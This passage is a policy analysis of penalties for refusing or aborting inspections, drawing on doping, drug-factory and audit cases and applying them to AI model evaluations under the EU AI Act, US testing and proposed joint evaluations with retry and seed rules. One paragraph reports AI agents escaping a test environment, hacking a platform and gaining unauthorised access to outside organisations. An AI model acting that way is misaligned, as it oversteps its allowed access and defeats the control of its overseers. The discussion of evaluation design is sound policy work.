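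The international swimming federation accepted the objection and cleared Sun, but WADA appealed. In 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided that Sun had no compelling justification for destroying the containers and banned him. The ban was eight years long because he had an earlier doping offence. Switzerland's supreme court then removed the president of the panel over alleged bias, and a new panel reheard the case. The new panel found both refusal and tampering, and set the ban at four years and three months under newer, more flexible rules, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Decision in the Matter World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Sun Yang* (2021). The Swiss court dismissed Sun's last appeal in March 2022, as The Vibes (2022) reported.

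The second panel accepted that the testers had made mistakes. In a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post, it wrote that the sample collection "was not pristine", but that its faults were not obvious enough to justify what Sun did, which it called "the wrong gamble to take". The panel did not have to decide whether Sun had taken any drug, which nobody could determine without the sample.

An athlete who doubts the testers can hand over the sample and challenge the procedure afterwards. This protects an athlete with a valid complaint, because a tribunal can throw out the result, and it preserves the evidence if the complaint is an excuse. The parties to a joint evaluation could similarly let a disputed run finish and keep the score sealed until they settle the dispute.

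### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make medicines for Americans, but it can't force a plant in India or China to let inspectors in. Under a 2012 law, a drug counts as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". This is called a deemed violation because the rule applies even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. Selling an adulterated drug in the United States is illegal, and the FDA can stop it at the border.

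The law lists no excuses, but the FDA's guidance allows for reasonable explanations. For example, a factory may keep an inspector out of a sterile area until the inspector puts on the protective clothing its staff must wear.

No comparison of refusals before and after 2012 seems to have been published, so the rule's effect is unknown. The penalty as written satisfies the condition, because losing the American market is about as bad as anything an inspection could lead to. But the FDA may hesitate to use it on a factory that makes a scarce medicine, and a manufacturer that knows this will expect R to be smaller than it would be if the law were always enforced.

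A 2022 case illustrates both this problem and the objection about faking. The drug company Intas let inspectors into a plant in India, where they found bags of shredded documents. They also reported that an employee had torn up records and poured acid on them. A company that destroys records before letting inspectors in is acting like a suspect who lies. Intas stopped production, which contributed to an American shortage of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. The FDA later restricted imports from the company but exempted some of its medicines.

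### Chinese companies and their auditors

Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to let the Board fully inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. About 200 Chinese companies still raised money from American investors.

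The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 finally added a penalty for refusing inspections. If a foreign authority's position prevented the Board from fully inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, had to ban trading in the company's shares and could not waive the ban. A company could not escape the ban on the grounds that its government was the one refusing.

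In August 2022, the Board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which audits to examine, see complete files and interview staff. It sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks, and in December it announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Congress then shortened the deadline from three years to two, so the penalty for any new refusal would come sooner.

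The timing is strong evidence that the threat worked. China resisted for years while the United States negotiated without a deadline, then gave way 20 months after Congress set one. But China's economy was also weak in 2022, which made foreign capital more valuable to it, so the law may not be the only reason China gave way.

The Board examined eight audits by two large firms and found serious deficiencies in seven, so the inspections were worthwhile. A deficient audit is one in which the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion; the company's accounts may still have been accurate. The Board said that such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection.

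Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, instead announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of meeting American requirements. Many observers suspected that the companies' audit files contained information the Chinese government did not want foreigners to see. If so, the penalty was too small to outweigh S, and leaving harmed these companies less than letting the inspectors in would have.

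### Exporters that block verification

A country may charge an anti-dumping duty on goods that a foreign firm sells there for less than it charges at home. To calculate the difference, called the dumping margin, officials ask for the firm's sales records and may visit to check them. If the firm "refuses access to, or otherwise does not provide, necessary information", the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets officials decide on the "facts available", often figures supplied by the firm's competitors in the importing country.

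This rule replaces the missing figure with an estimate, so its effect depends on how high the estimate is. A firm whose true margin is 60 per cent has reason to withhold its books if officials would then assume 40. Under the agreement, a firm that doesn't cooperate may therefore get a less favourable result than one that does, and American law lets officials choose facts that count against the uncooperative firm.

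How much extra they may add has been controversial. The Commerce Department decided that the Italian pasta maker De Cecco had not cooperated and assigned it a margin of 46.67 per cent, a figure taken from its competitors' complaint. The courts cut this to 24.31 per cent. An appeals court said in 2000 that the figure should be a reasonable estimate of the firm's real margin, "albeit with some built-in increase intended as a deterrent to non-compliance". In 2015 Congress freed the department from having to estimate what a firm would have paid if it had cooperated.

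The WTO's judges have also protected firms that tried to cooperate. In a 2001 case about hot-rolled steel, they ruled that the United States had wrongly penalised Kawasaki Steel for missing data. An American joint venture half owned by Kawasaki had the data but refused to provide it, and was also one of the companies asking for the duties. If the reason for the missing data had not mattered, a rival could have withheld evidence and then benefited from its absence.

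There is much more evidence that the rule raises duties than that it makes firms disclose their records. The economist Bruce Blonigen found in *Evolving Discretionary Practices of U.S. Antidumping Activity* (2006) that average American dumping margins rose from about 15 per cent in the early 1980s to more than 60 per cent by 2000. He attributed most of the rise to the Commerce Department's discretionary choices, including its use of facts available. Small exporters may still refuse because answering the questionnaires and hosting the officials costs more than their American sales are worth.

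### Which rules changed behaviour

The largest measured changes came from blood warrants and the delisting law, both of which removed the advantage of refusing. With a warrant, the police get a reading even if the driver refuses. Under the delisting law, China could still keep its auditors' files closed, but about 200 companies would then lose access to American investors. The law also set a fixed deadline that officials could not quietly let pass.

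The heavier penalties for refusing a breath test had no clear effect because many of them still left drivers better off refusing than giving a reading. They also relied on drivers, some of them drunk, to weigh the consequences carefully at the roadside. Governments and AI developers have lawyers and more time, so they should be less affected by ignorance of the rules and respond more to the size of the penalty.

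England's rule is an intermediate case. The penalty for silence was uncertain, since a suspect could not know what a court would infer, but it was easy to avoid, because a guilty suspect could talk to the police without telling the truth. Part of the fall in silence may therefore have come from suspects who talked but still withheld the same information, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

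Warrants would be the best model for arms control if anyone could issue them. But no judge can order a state to take a test, and only the developer can lawfully run a model whose weights it keeps to itself. Those who want the result must penalize refusal instead, and a party with a valuable enough secret can still withdraw, as PetroChina did.

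## What happens now when an AI developer refuses or leaves an evaluation?

The European Commission can now fine an AI developer for refusing to let it test a model, whatever the test would have found. The developer must give the Commission access, much as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must give access to inspectors. American federal testing is officially voluntary, but in June 2026 the government restricted two developers' newest models by other means. Most other rules on refusal are proposals or private agreements.

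| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What refusing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with no known demand for access yet | A fine for breaching the access duty |
| US federal testing | Voluntary, on unpublished terms | Nothing on paper; perhaps limits on release |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Proposal | Consultation, then an inspection if the treaty's council agrees |
| Approval before training or release | Proposal | No approval, and perhaps no advanced chips |
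| Joint evaluation between companies | Voluntary | Whatever the companies have agreed |

### The European access duty

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful ones. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, can test a model to check compliance when the developer's answers to formal questions were insufficient, or to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. Its request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

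*Article 101* sets those fines at up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the developer withheld access intentionally or negligently, but it does not have to show that the model was dangerous. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

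The maximum fine for refusing an evaluation is the same as for breaking the Act's safety rules. If fines were the only consequence, even a developer certain to fail would gain little by refusing. But the European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and losing European customers could cost far more than 3 per cent of turnover. A developer that expected a very bad result might therefore prefer the fine for refusing. A penalty that grew every day would make refusing less attractive, but Article 101 mentions periodic payments only in passing and expressly grants only the power to impose fines.

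*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. This could expose valuable secrets, so even some developers with safe models might be tempted to refuse. The outside experts who do the testing must keep what they learn confidential. If a developer objects that an expert is not independent, the Commission rules on the objection.

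In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Refusing access might well count as the infringement, but the Commission would still need other evidence that the model posed such a risk.

The regulation does not let the Commission presume from a refusal that a model is unsafe. However, if a developer claims that its documents contain business secrets but does not justify the claim when asked, the Commission may treat the documents as containing none.

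### What if the model crashes during a European test?

The regulation has no specific rule for crashes, but the Commission's access decision can set a minimum speed and capacity for the service, and the developer must ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede the test. A developer whose servers kept failing could therefore be in breach even if nobody proved that it had stopped them on purpose.

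The Commission would still have to find at least negligence to impose a fine. A single crash would hardly be enough, since ordinary servers fail on a few days in every thousand. Repeated crashes would be stronger evidence of negligence, especially if the developer had not tried to fix the cause.

The regulation is more explicit about documents. If a file won't open, it counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender promptly and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The same approach would work well for a crashed test, because the developer could repair the fault and rerun the test before anyone drew a conclusion.

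The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logs of the Commission's access to the model. This keeps the test questions secret and makes it harder for the developer to stop a test because it is going badly. But those logs might show why a server failed, so a developer that turned them off could struggle to prove that a crash was real. The Commission could reduce this problem by letting the developer log hardware faults but not questions and answers.

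### Has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks and uses its powers if those talks are not enough.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By 1 September the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

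*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests. That summer, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

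*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

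There is no public report that the Commission has demanded access to a model under Article 92 or fined anyone for refusing it. The duty to grant access is untested, as is the ban on refusing a chemical weapons challenge inspection, but the duty is only four months old.

The first refusal might lead to a dispute over whether the Act applies. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. A developer with a safe model might refuse on this ground just to avoid setting a precedent, so its refusal would reveal little about the model.

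Before August, developers had no duty to admit the Commission's testers, and their responses varied. In May, OpenAI offered access to its new model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission would ensure access to Mythos from August if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

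The EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Commission's new powers may have helped, though the agency does not hold them itself, and Anthropic may simply have been widening access in stages. Either way, the delay is weak evidence about safety, because a developer might hold back a model that is good at hacking out of concern about who could get hold of it.

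### American tests are voluntary on paper

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US government test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, runs these tests, and developers take part voluntarily.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without authority from Congress.

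On its face, the order attaches no consequence to refusing a test, but the government soon imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, as PYMNTS reports. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

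These restrictions do not appear to have been penalties for refusing a test. The reports give security fears as the reason for the controls on Anthropic. But the restrictions suggest that the government could penalise a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme works as compulsory licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only".

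If they are right, a developer that declines a test may be unable to release its model freely, but taking the test could also give the government a reason to restrict the model. The developer can't predict the consequences of either choice with much confidence. Publishing the testing framework might help, but the administration reportedly finished it in early August and kept it secret. Saif Khan, an adviser in the previous administration, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

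A state law can create a clearer duty. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, so a developer that refused one would break the law. In Congress, the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act are still proposals.

### When one government forbids what another demands

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could face a European demand for access that its own government forbids it to meet.

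The American delisting law made no exception for Chinese companies in a similar position. The EU's rules are more flexible, because the Commission must consider how serious the infringement is and whether the fine is proportionate. But the developer would still be intentionally withholding access, and nobody knows how a court would treat its excuse.

A refusal forced by such a ban would reveal almost nothing about the model.

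### A treaty that makes refusal almost unnecessary

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty under which a challenge inspection would need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The inspected party would also have to approve the inspectors.

Stopping a chemical weapons challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, but under a consensus rule a single member can block an inspection. Unless the rules barred an accused state from voting, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre by withholding agreement. It would not breach any duty to grant access, because the inspection would never have been approved.

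A blocked vote would also be ambiguous evidence, since a founding member might block it only to guard military secrets or protect an ally. Managed access could help guard the secrets, but only after the Council had agreed to an inspection.

Because states must approve inspectors, a party to the AI treaty could also lawfully avoid inspection by objecting to one inspector after another. Assad's government held up talks on its chemical weapons by refusing a visa to one expert. The parties could limit this by approving a list of inspectors before any dispute arose and allowing each state only a few later objections.

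One argument for the consensus rule is that neither the United States nor China is likely to join a treaty that lets others send inspectors into its most sensitive facilities against its will. The draft openly gives the two countries a special role because an agreement would not work without them.

The draft also relies less on challenge inspections than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Outside monitored facilities, it bans any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A state with a larger secret cluster would break this rule even if the chips only ran a harmless chatbot, so nobody would have to prove what the chips were for.

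Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities. A state that wanted to keep them from seeing something would have to obstruct or expel inspectors who were already there, which would be much more conspicuous than blocking a vote. The draft also bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, so a state that refused monitoring could not lawfully start one.

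Governments could also rely on intelligence, power consumption data and whistleblowers. If they became convinced that a state was cheating, they could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt its AI development. The consensus rule is therefore risky for the state it protects. A rival that can't get an inspection may act on its suspicion, and an innocent state that blocked the vote would have lost its best chance to clear itself.

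### Withholding approval until there is a result

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests another way to deal with a developer that will not cooperate. Governments could allow only companies that submit to oversight to accumulate the chips needed to train the most advanced models. Regulators might later have to approve each large training run in advance, and would do so only if satisfied that the risk was low. Belfield also proposes an international version, in which a state without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

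Such a rule resembles a rebuttable presumption because the developer has to supply the evidence, but the regulator does not have to determine why evidence is missing. Whether a test crashes or the developer aborts it strategically, the developer still has no approval, so aborting would not help a developer with a dangerous model. A developer with a safe model would have good reason to use reliable equipment and run the test again.

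This works only if the developer still needs something the regulator can withhold. It would do little about a model that is already in use, or a developer that already has enough chips. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power, and says the proposals would be much less compelling if training across many sites or better algorithms changed that.

Research on verification has focused more on how to get a trustworthy result than on what should happen without one. For example, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss how two countries could test a model in secure hardware, but they deliberately leave out enforcement.

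### Companies that test each other

Developers that evaluate each other's models cannot withhold a licence if one of them withdraws. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. If one had withdrawn, the other could still have learned a good deal by testing the public version with its usual safeguards in place.

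That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said OpenAI could still use them for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Without that exception, the commercial dispute could have ended OpenAI's safety testing of Claude, and an outsider might have wondered whether Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

A failed run would have mattered little in the enclave trials so far, because the evaluators could have tested the same or a similar model elsewhere. With an unreleased model, they would have no other version to test, and only an agreement made beforehand could settle whether to count an aborted run as a failed test, repeat it or disregard it.

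## Would an abort rule keep rivals in a joint AI evaluation?

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The deal would have been legally binding and covered only models already on sale, and neither company would have kept the other's data, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reports that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. They may try again, since OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

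An abort would have mattered little in an evaluation of public models, but a deal to evaluate unreleased ones would need a rule for aborts. A rule harsh enough to stop cheating might also keep out honest developers whose machines sometimes crash.

### What the penalty costs an honest developer

Suppose two developers are considering such a deal. A developer that failed the test would lose 100, mostly in sales and trust. It would also lose 100 if its run were aborted for any reason, so it would gain nothing by stopping the run after seeing a failing score. Taking part is worth 5, because the developer learns how its rival's model did and can reassure its customers. A compliant model fails 1 per cent of the time by chance.

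If c is the crash rate, a compliant developer's expected cost is

100 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.01].

The first term is the chance of a crash, and the second is the chance that the run finishes but the model fails. At a crash rate of 2 per cent, the expected loss is 2.98, so the developer joins, with an expected net gain of about 2. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5.95, so the developer stays out. The developer breaks even at a crash rate of about 4 per cent.

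A one-day test on a single server should stay well below that, but a ten-day test has almost a 5 per cent chance of crashing if the failure rate is 0.5 per cent a day. The penalty therefore discourages long tests most, which are often the most informative.

Both developers have to join, so the one with the less reliable machines decides whether there is a deal. If one has a crash rate of 2 per cent and the other 5 per cent, the second stays out and the first loses its gain of 2. The first would do better to use part of that gain to help its rival find a more reliable server.

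They could also lower the penalty for an abort to 80, and the developer with a 5 per cent crash rate would then just be willing to join. But a developer that had seen a failing score would abort, because 80 is less than 100.

### What a free retry does

A better option is to keep the penalty at 100 and let a developer repeat an aborted run once without penalty. A compliant developer is then penalized for an abort only if both runs crash, so c² replaces c in the formula.

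| Crash rate | Expected cost, one run | Expected cost with a free retry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 2.0 |

With a retry, a compliant developer would join at any crash rate up to about 20 per cent. Almost all its remaining expected loss comes from the 1 per cent chance that its model fails.

The table's figures apply only if crashes are independent. If 2 per cent of set-ups have a fault that stops every run, and the rest crash in 1 per cent of runs, the expected loss with a retry rises from 1.1 to 3.0. The developer still joins, but has much less to gain.

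A free retry also helps violators. Take a developer whose model breaks the agreed limits and has a 60 per cent chance of failing any one run. Without a retry, it passes 40 per cent of the time. If it can see its score before the rival does, it can abort a failing first run and try again. Its chance of passing rises to

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

Two free retries would raise a violator's chance of passing to 78 per cent. Retries would also make a pass worth less to everyone else. If one developer in ten is a violator, allowing one retry raises the share of passes that belong to violators from about 4 per cent to almost 7 per cent.

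### Fixing the test and the seed in advance

The violator gains from a retry only because the second run might turn out differently. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave the same compressed model 500 questions from a standard knowledge test in three computer set-ups, one of them an enclave. The model answered 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent correctly. The researchers attribute such differences to chance in how the model chooses its words. A model close to the pass mark could easily fail one run and pass the next.

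A computer's random choices usually follow from a starting number called a *seed*. With the same seed, a program picks the same questions in the same order, and the model picks the same word wherever several are likely. If the parties fix the model, the questions and the seed before the first run, a retry should repeat that run exactly. The violator who aborts a failing run will then fail again, so its chance of passing stays at 40 per cent.

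Neither side should be able to choose the seed. Each can send the enclave a secret random number, and the enclave can combine the two.

Retries rarely repeat a result exactly, because AI chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word and then the rest of the answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats controlling this randomness as a separate technical problem. But even imperfect repetition removes most of the advantage of retrying. If nine in ten retries give the same result and the tenth gives an independent one, the violator's chance of passing is 42.4 per cent.

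The parties also need a record of every run that starts. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave signs a statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes it in a log. That prevents anyone from swapping the test afterwards. But the statement is logged only with the result, so an aborted run would leave no entry. An evaluator could record these runs too by issuing a one-time number for each run, as in attestation, and logging it at the start.

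Retrying single questions carries a similar risk. Software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can automatically repeat a question that ends in an error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if only certain questions trigger the error, the model gets more attempts at those questions and may do better on them. It advises checking afterwards whether the repeated questions have unusual scores. The software can also recover finished answers after a crash, so a retry covers only the rest. In an enclave, this would leave the developer less to discard, as long as the saved answers stayed encrypted.

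If the parties can't make a run repeatable, they can ask for more evidence after a good result. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) uses the example of American liver transplants, where clinics must update patients' test results on a schedule but may also report early. Clinics promptly report changes that move a patient up the waiting list and delay reporting those that move a patient down. In the paper's model, the decision-maker can't tell whether someone who reports nothing has done no test or is hiding a bad result. When private testing is cheap enough to make such hiding worthwhile, the best policy tends to be to request another test after a favourable report.

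In a joint evaluation, the evaluator could require a third run, with new questions, from any developer that passed on its retry. The violator's chance of passing overall would fall from 64 to about 50 per cent. For a compliant developer with a 5 per cent crash rate, the expected cost would rise only from 1.2 to 1.5.

### What score should stand in for a missing one?

Many tests produce a score instead of a pass or a fail, so the rule has to set a *deemed score*, the number that replaces a missing one. American colleges that make admission tests optional face the same choice. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) models a college that assigns a score to applicants who don't send one. Applicants send their own score only if it is higher, so if the assigned score is low enough, everyone sends theirs.

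Many colleges instead promise not to penalise applicants who leave out their scores. Dessein and colleagues interpret this to mean that the college assigns these applicants the score it would expect from the rest of their application and ignores their decision to withhold. They cite a report that fewer than half of early applicants in the autumn of 2022 sent test scores.

The next table applies three deemed scores to the crash model. In this model, all safety scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a developer sees its score before anyone else, and the crash rate is 2 per cent. The middle row uses the score that fully sceptical observers would infer from a missing result.

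| Deemed score | Runs with no result | Their average true score | What a crash costs an average developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 14% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 51% | 0.26 | 0 |

Scoring every aborted evaluation as zero ends strategic aborts, because no real score is lower. But it also penalises developers whose machines crash. If a crash has probability c, an average compliant developer, which would otherwise have scored 0.5, expects to lose c/2, or 0.01 points at a crash rate of 2 per cent. A developer that would have scored 0.9 expects to lose almost twice as much. This is a drawback because an agreement most needs to attract the developers with the safest models.

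*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in machine learning. A college or lender can force applicants to reveal everything by rejecting anyone who leaves something out, but this works well only if nobody has an innocent reason for missing information. Some applicants took only one of two admission tests because their school required that one, and they look the same as applicants who took both and hid the worse result.

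Allowing one retry without penalty greatly reduces the points honest developers can expect to lose when an abort scores zero. If the zero applies only after two aborts, and crashes are independent, the expected loss falls from c/2 to c²/2, where c is the crash rate. At a crash rate of 2 per cent, the loss with a retry is 0.0002 points.

A rule that scores missing runs as zero is also tempting to waive. If it works, every missing run is a real crash, and everyone knows the developer probably had an ordinary score. The rival may then feel it should be lenient. But if developers expect leniency, those with bad scores will start aborting again. The parties therefore have to commit to the rule before the test and allow leniency only through the retry.

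The parties can apply the same choice to single questions. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four questions. The model gets one right and one wrong, an error interrupts the third, and the grading program produces an unreadable verdict on the fourth. The software leaves out the last two and reports 50 per cent. If it counted the third as wrong but still left out the fourth, it would report 33 per cent.

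UK AISI counts an unusable answer from the model as wrong, but drops the question if the grading program gives an unusable verdict. A joint evaluation could apply the same rule to whole runs, so that the developer isn't penalized for faults in the evaluator's questions.

### What developers did when they could hide their scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking, which developers often quote. Developers can also test unreleased models there under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected data from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that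 handle images.

A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than it should, because the best score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues tried this with models from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

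LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. The scores of the two identical models were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this gain fades as new users vote.

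The operator is probably right that Singh and colleagues overstated the size of the effect. The result of their simulation depends on how much they assumed the versions would differ, and they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. They never saw the private scores of Meta's models, so they can't say what Meta hid. But neither side disputes that developers could test many versions and keep the results private.

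The operator's best argument, that new votes gradually correct a lucky score on a live website, also doesn't apply to a joint evaluation. An enclave test produces one score and stops, so a lucky score would remain uncorrected.

Singh and colleagues proposed banning developers from retracting a score. LMArena, the operator, chose to label scores instead. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 people have voted on it. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model mid-test, and LMArena tells them its score privately. They lose nothing by withdrawing, so this is roughly what a joint evaluation without an abort rule would look like.

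### Testing in private and never joining

An abort rule does not stop a developer from running its own tests first and signing only if they go well. In the worked example, a developer with a 60 per cent chance of failing would risk a loss of 60 for a gain of 5, so it would stay out, as would a developer with only a 5 per cent chance of failing.

Developers could sign up before they know the results, for instance by agreeing to test every model above a certain size before they train it. But this makes joining more expensive. If a developer expects one in ten of its future models to be a violator with a 60 per cent chance of failing, its average chance of failing is

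0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

The expected loss is about 7, so taking part has to be worth more than 5. Large customers could provide the difference by buying only tested models, and a government could do so by requiring tests before release.

Legal liability, however, may discourage developers from joining. Ehsan argues that if a rival warns a developer about a model and the developer releases it anyway, the warning becomes written evidence that the developer knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability would be "enormous". A developer that never joins avoids creating that evidence. The argument comes from an investment column, but a developer's lawyers would surely think of it, and it supports Ehsan's conclusion that voluntary testing between rivals is unstable.

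Forcing developers to publish their in-house results might backfire. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) recounts a 1985 finding by the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite that a seller who doesn't yet know a product's quality won't test it if any result must be published. When publication is voluntary, the seller does test, and unravelling makes it reveal everything. An AI developer has other reasons to test its model, so it is unlikely to stop altogether, but it might avoid questions whose answers it doesn't want on record.

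### Quitting early and pleading secrecy

A developer could sign, enjoy the publicity, and leave before the first result because its in-house tests had gone badly. To prevent this, the agreement can set a date after which leaving counts as an abort. The date should come before the developer has a finished model to test privately. If an abort means a loss of 100, even the developer with a 60 per cent chance of failing is better off taking the test. The parties can also agree not to advertise the deal until both results are out, so that neither gains the 5 from publicity just by signing.

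Fear of revealing secrets is harder to deal with because it is often justified. Ehsan points out that a rival with access to a model learns its weaknesses and could use its answers to train a cheaper copy. With a 5 per cent crash rate and a free retry, a compliant developer gains 5 and expects to lose 1.2, so it comes out ahead only if any secrets the test might reveal would lose it less than 3.8. An enclave that outputs only a score should keep the loss from most secrets below that.

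The parties should settle objections about secrecy before they finalize the test, when nobody knows the result. If a developer objects during the run, the score can stay sealed until a neutral examiner has ruled on the objection. An objection first raised late in the run should carry little weight unless something new has happened.

In an evaluation between states, a developer might reasonably refuse from the start. Scher and Thiergart consider secure testing in enclaves nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but say that existing hardware may not be secure enough for international verification. They suggest using a data centre that both sides trust instead. This would also prevent the developer from shutting down the test, but the evaluator might find it harder to confirm that it was testing the right model.

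### Provoking the rival's abort

An abort penalty of 100 gives the rival a reason to sabotage the run, for instance with a question that exhausts the machine's memory. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model, so their protocol does not protect against this sabotage.

Even a small risk of sabotage can prevent the deal. Suppose the hardware crashes in 2 per cent of runs and the developer thinks its rival would sabotage another 3 per cent. Without a retry, the developer's expected loss is 5.9, so it stays out.

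The best protection is to penalize whoever's material stopped the run, as UK AISI's scoring rule does for single questions. The penalty shouldn't go to the rival, because compensation would reward sabotage, but it could go to a neutral fund. The rival would still benefit from a competitor's delay, so the penalty for a deliberate attack should be as large as the developer's penalty for a deliberate abort.

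### Ignoring a penalty that nobody can enforce

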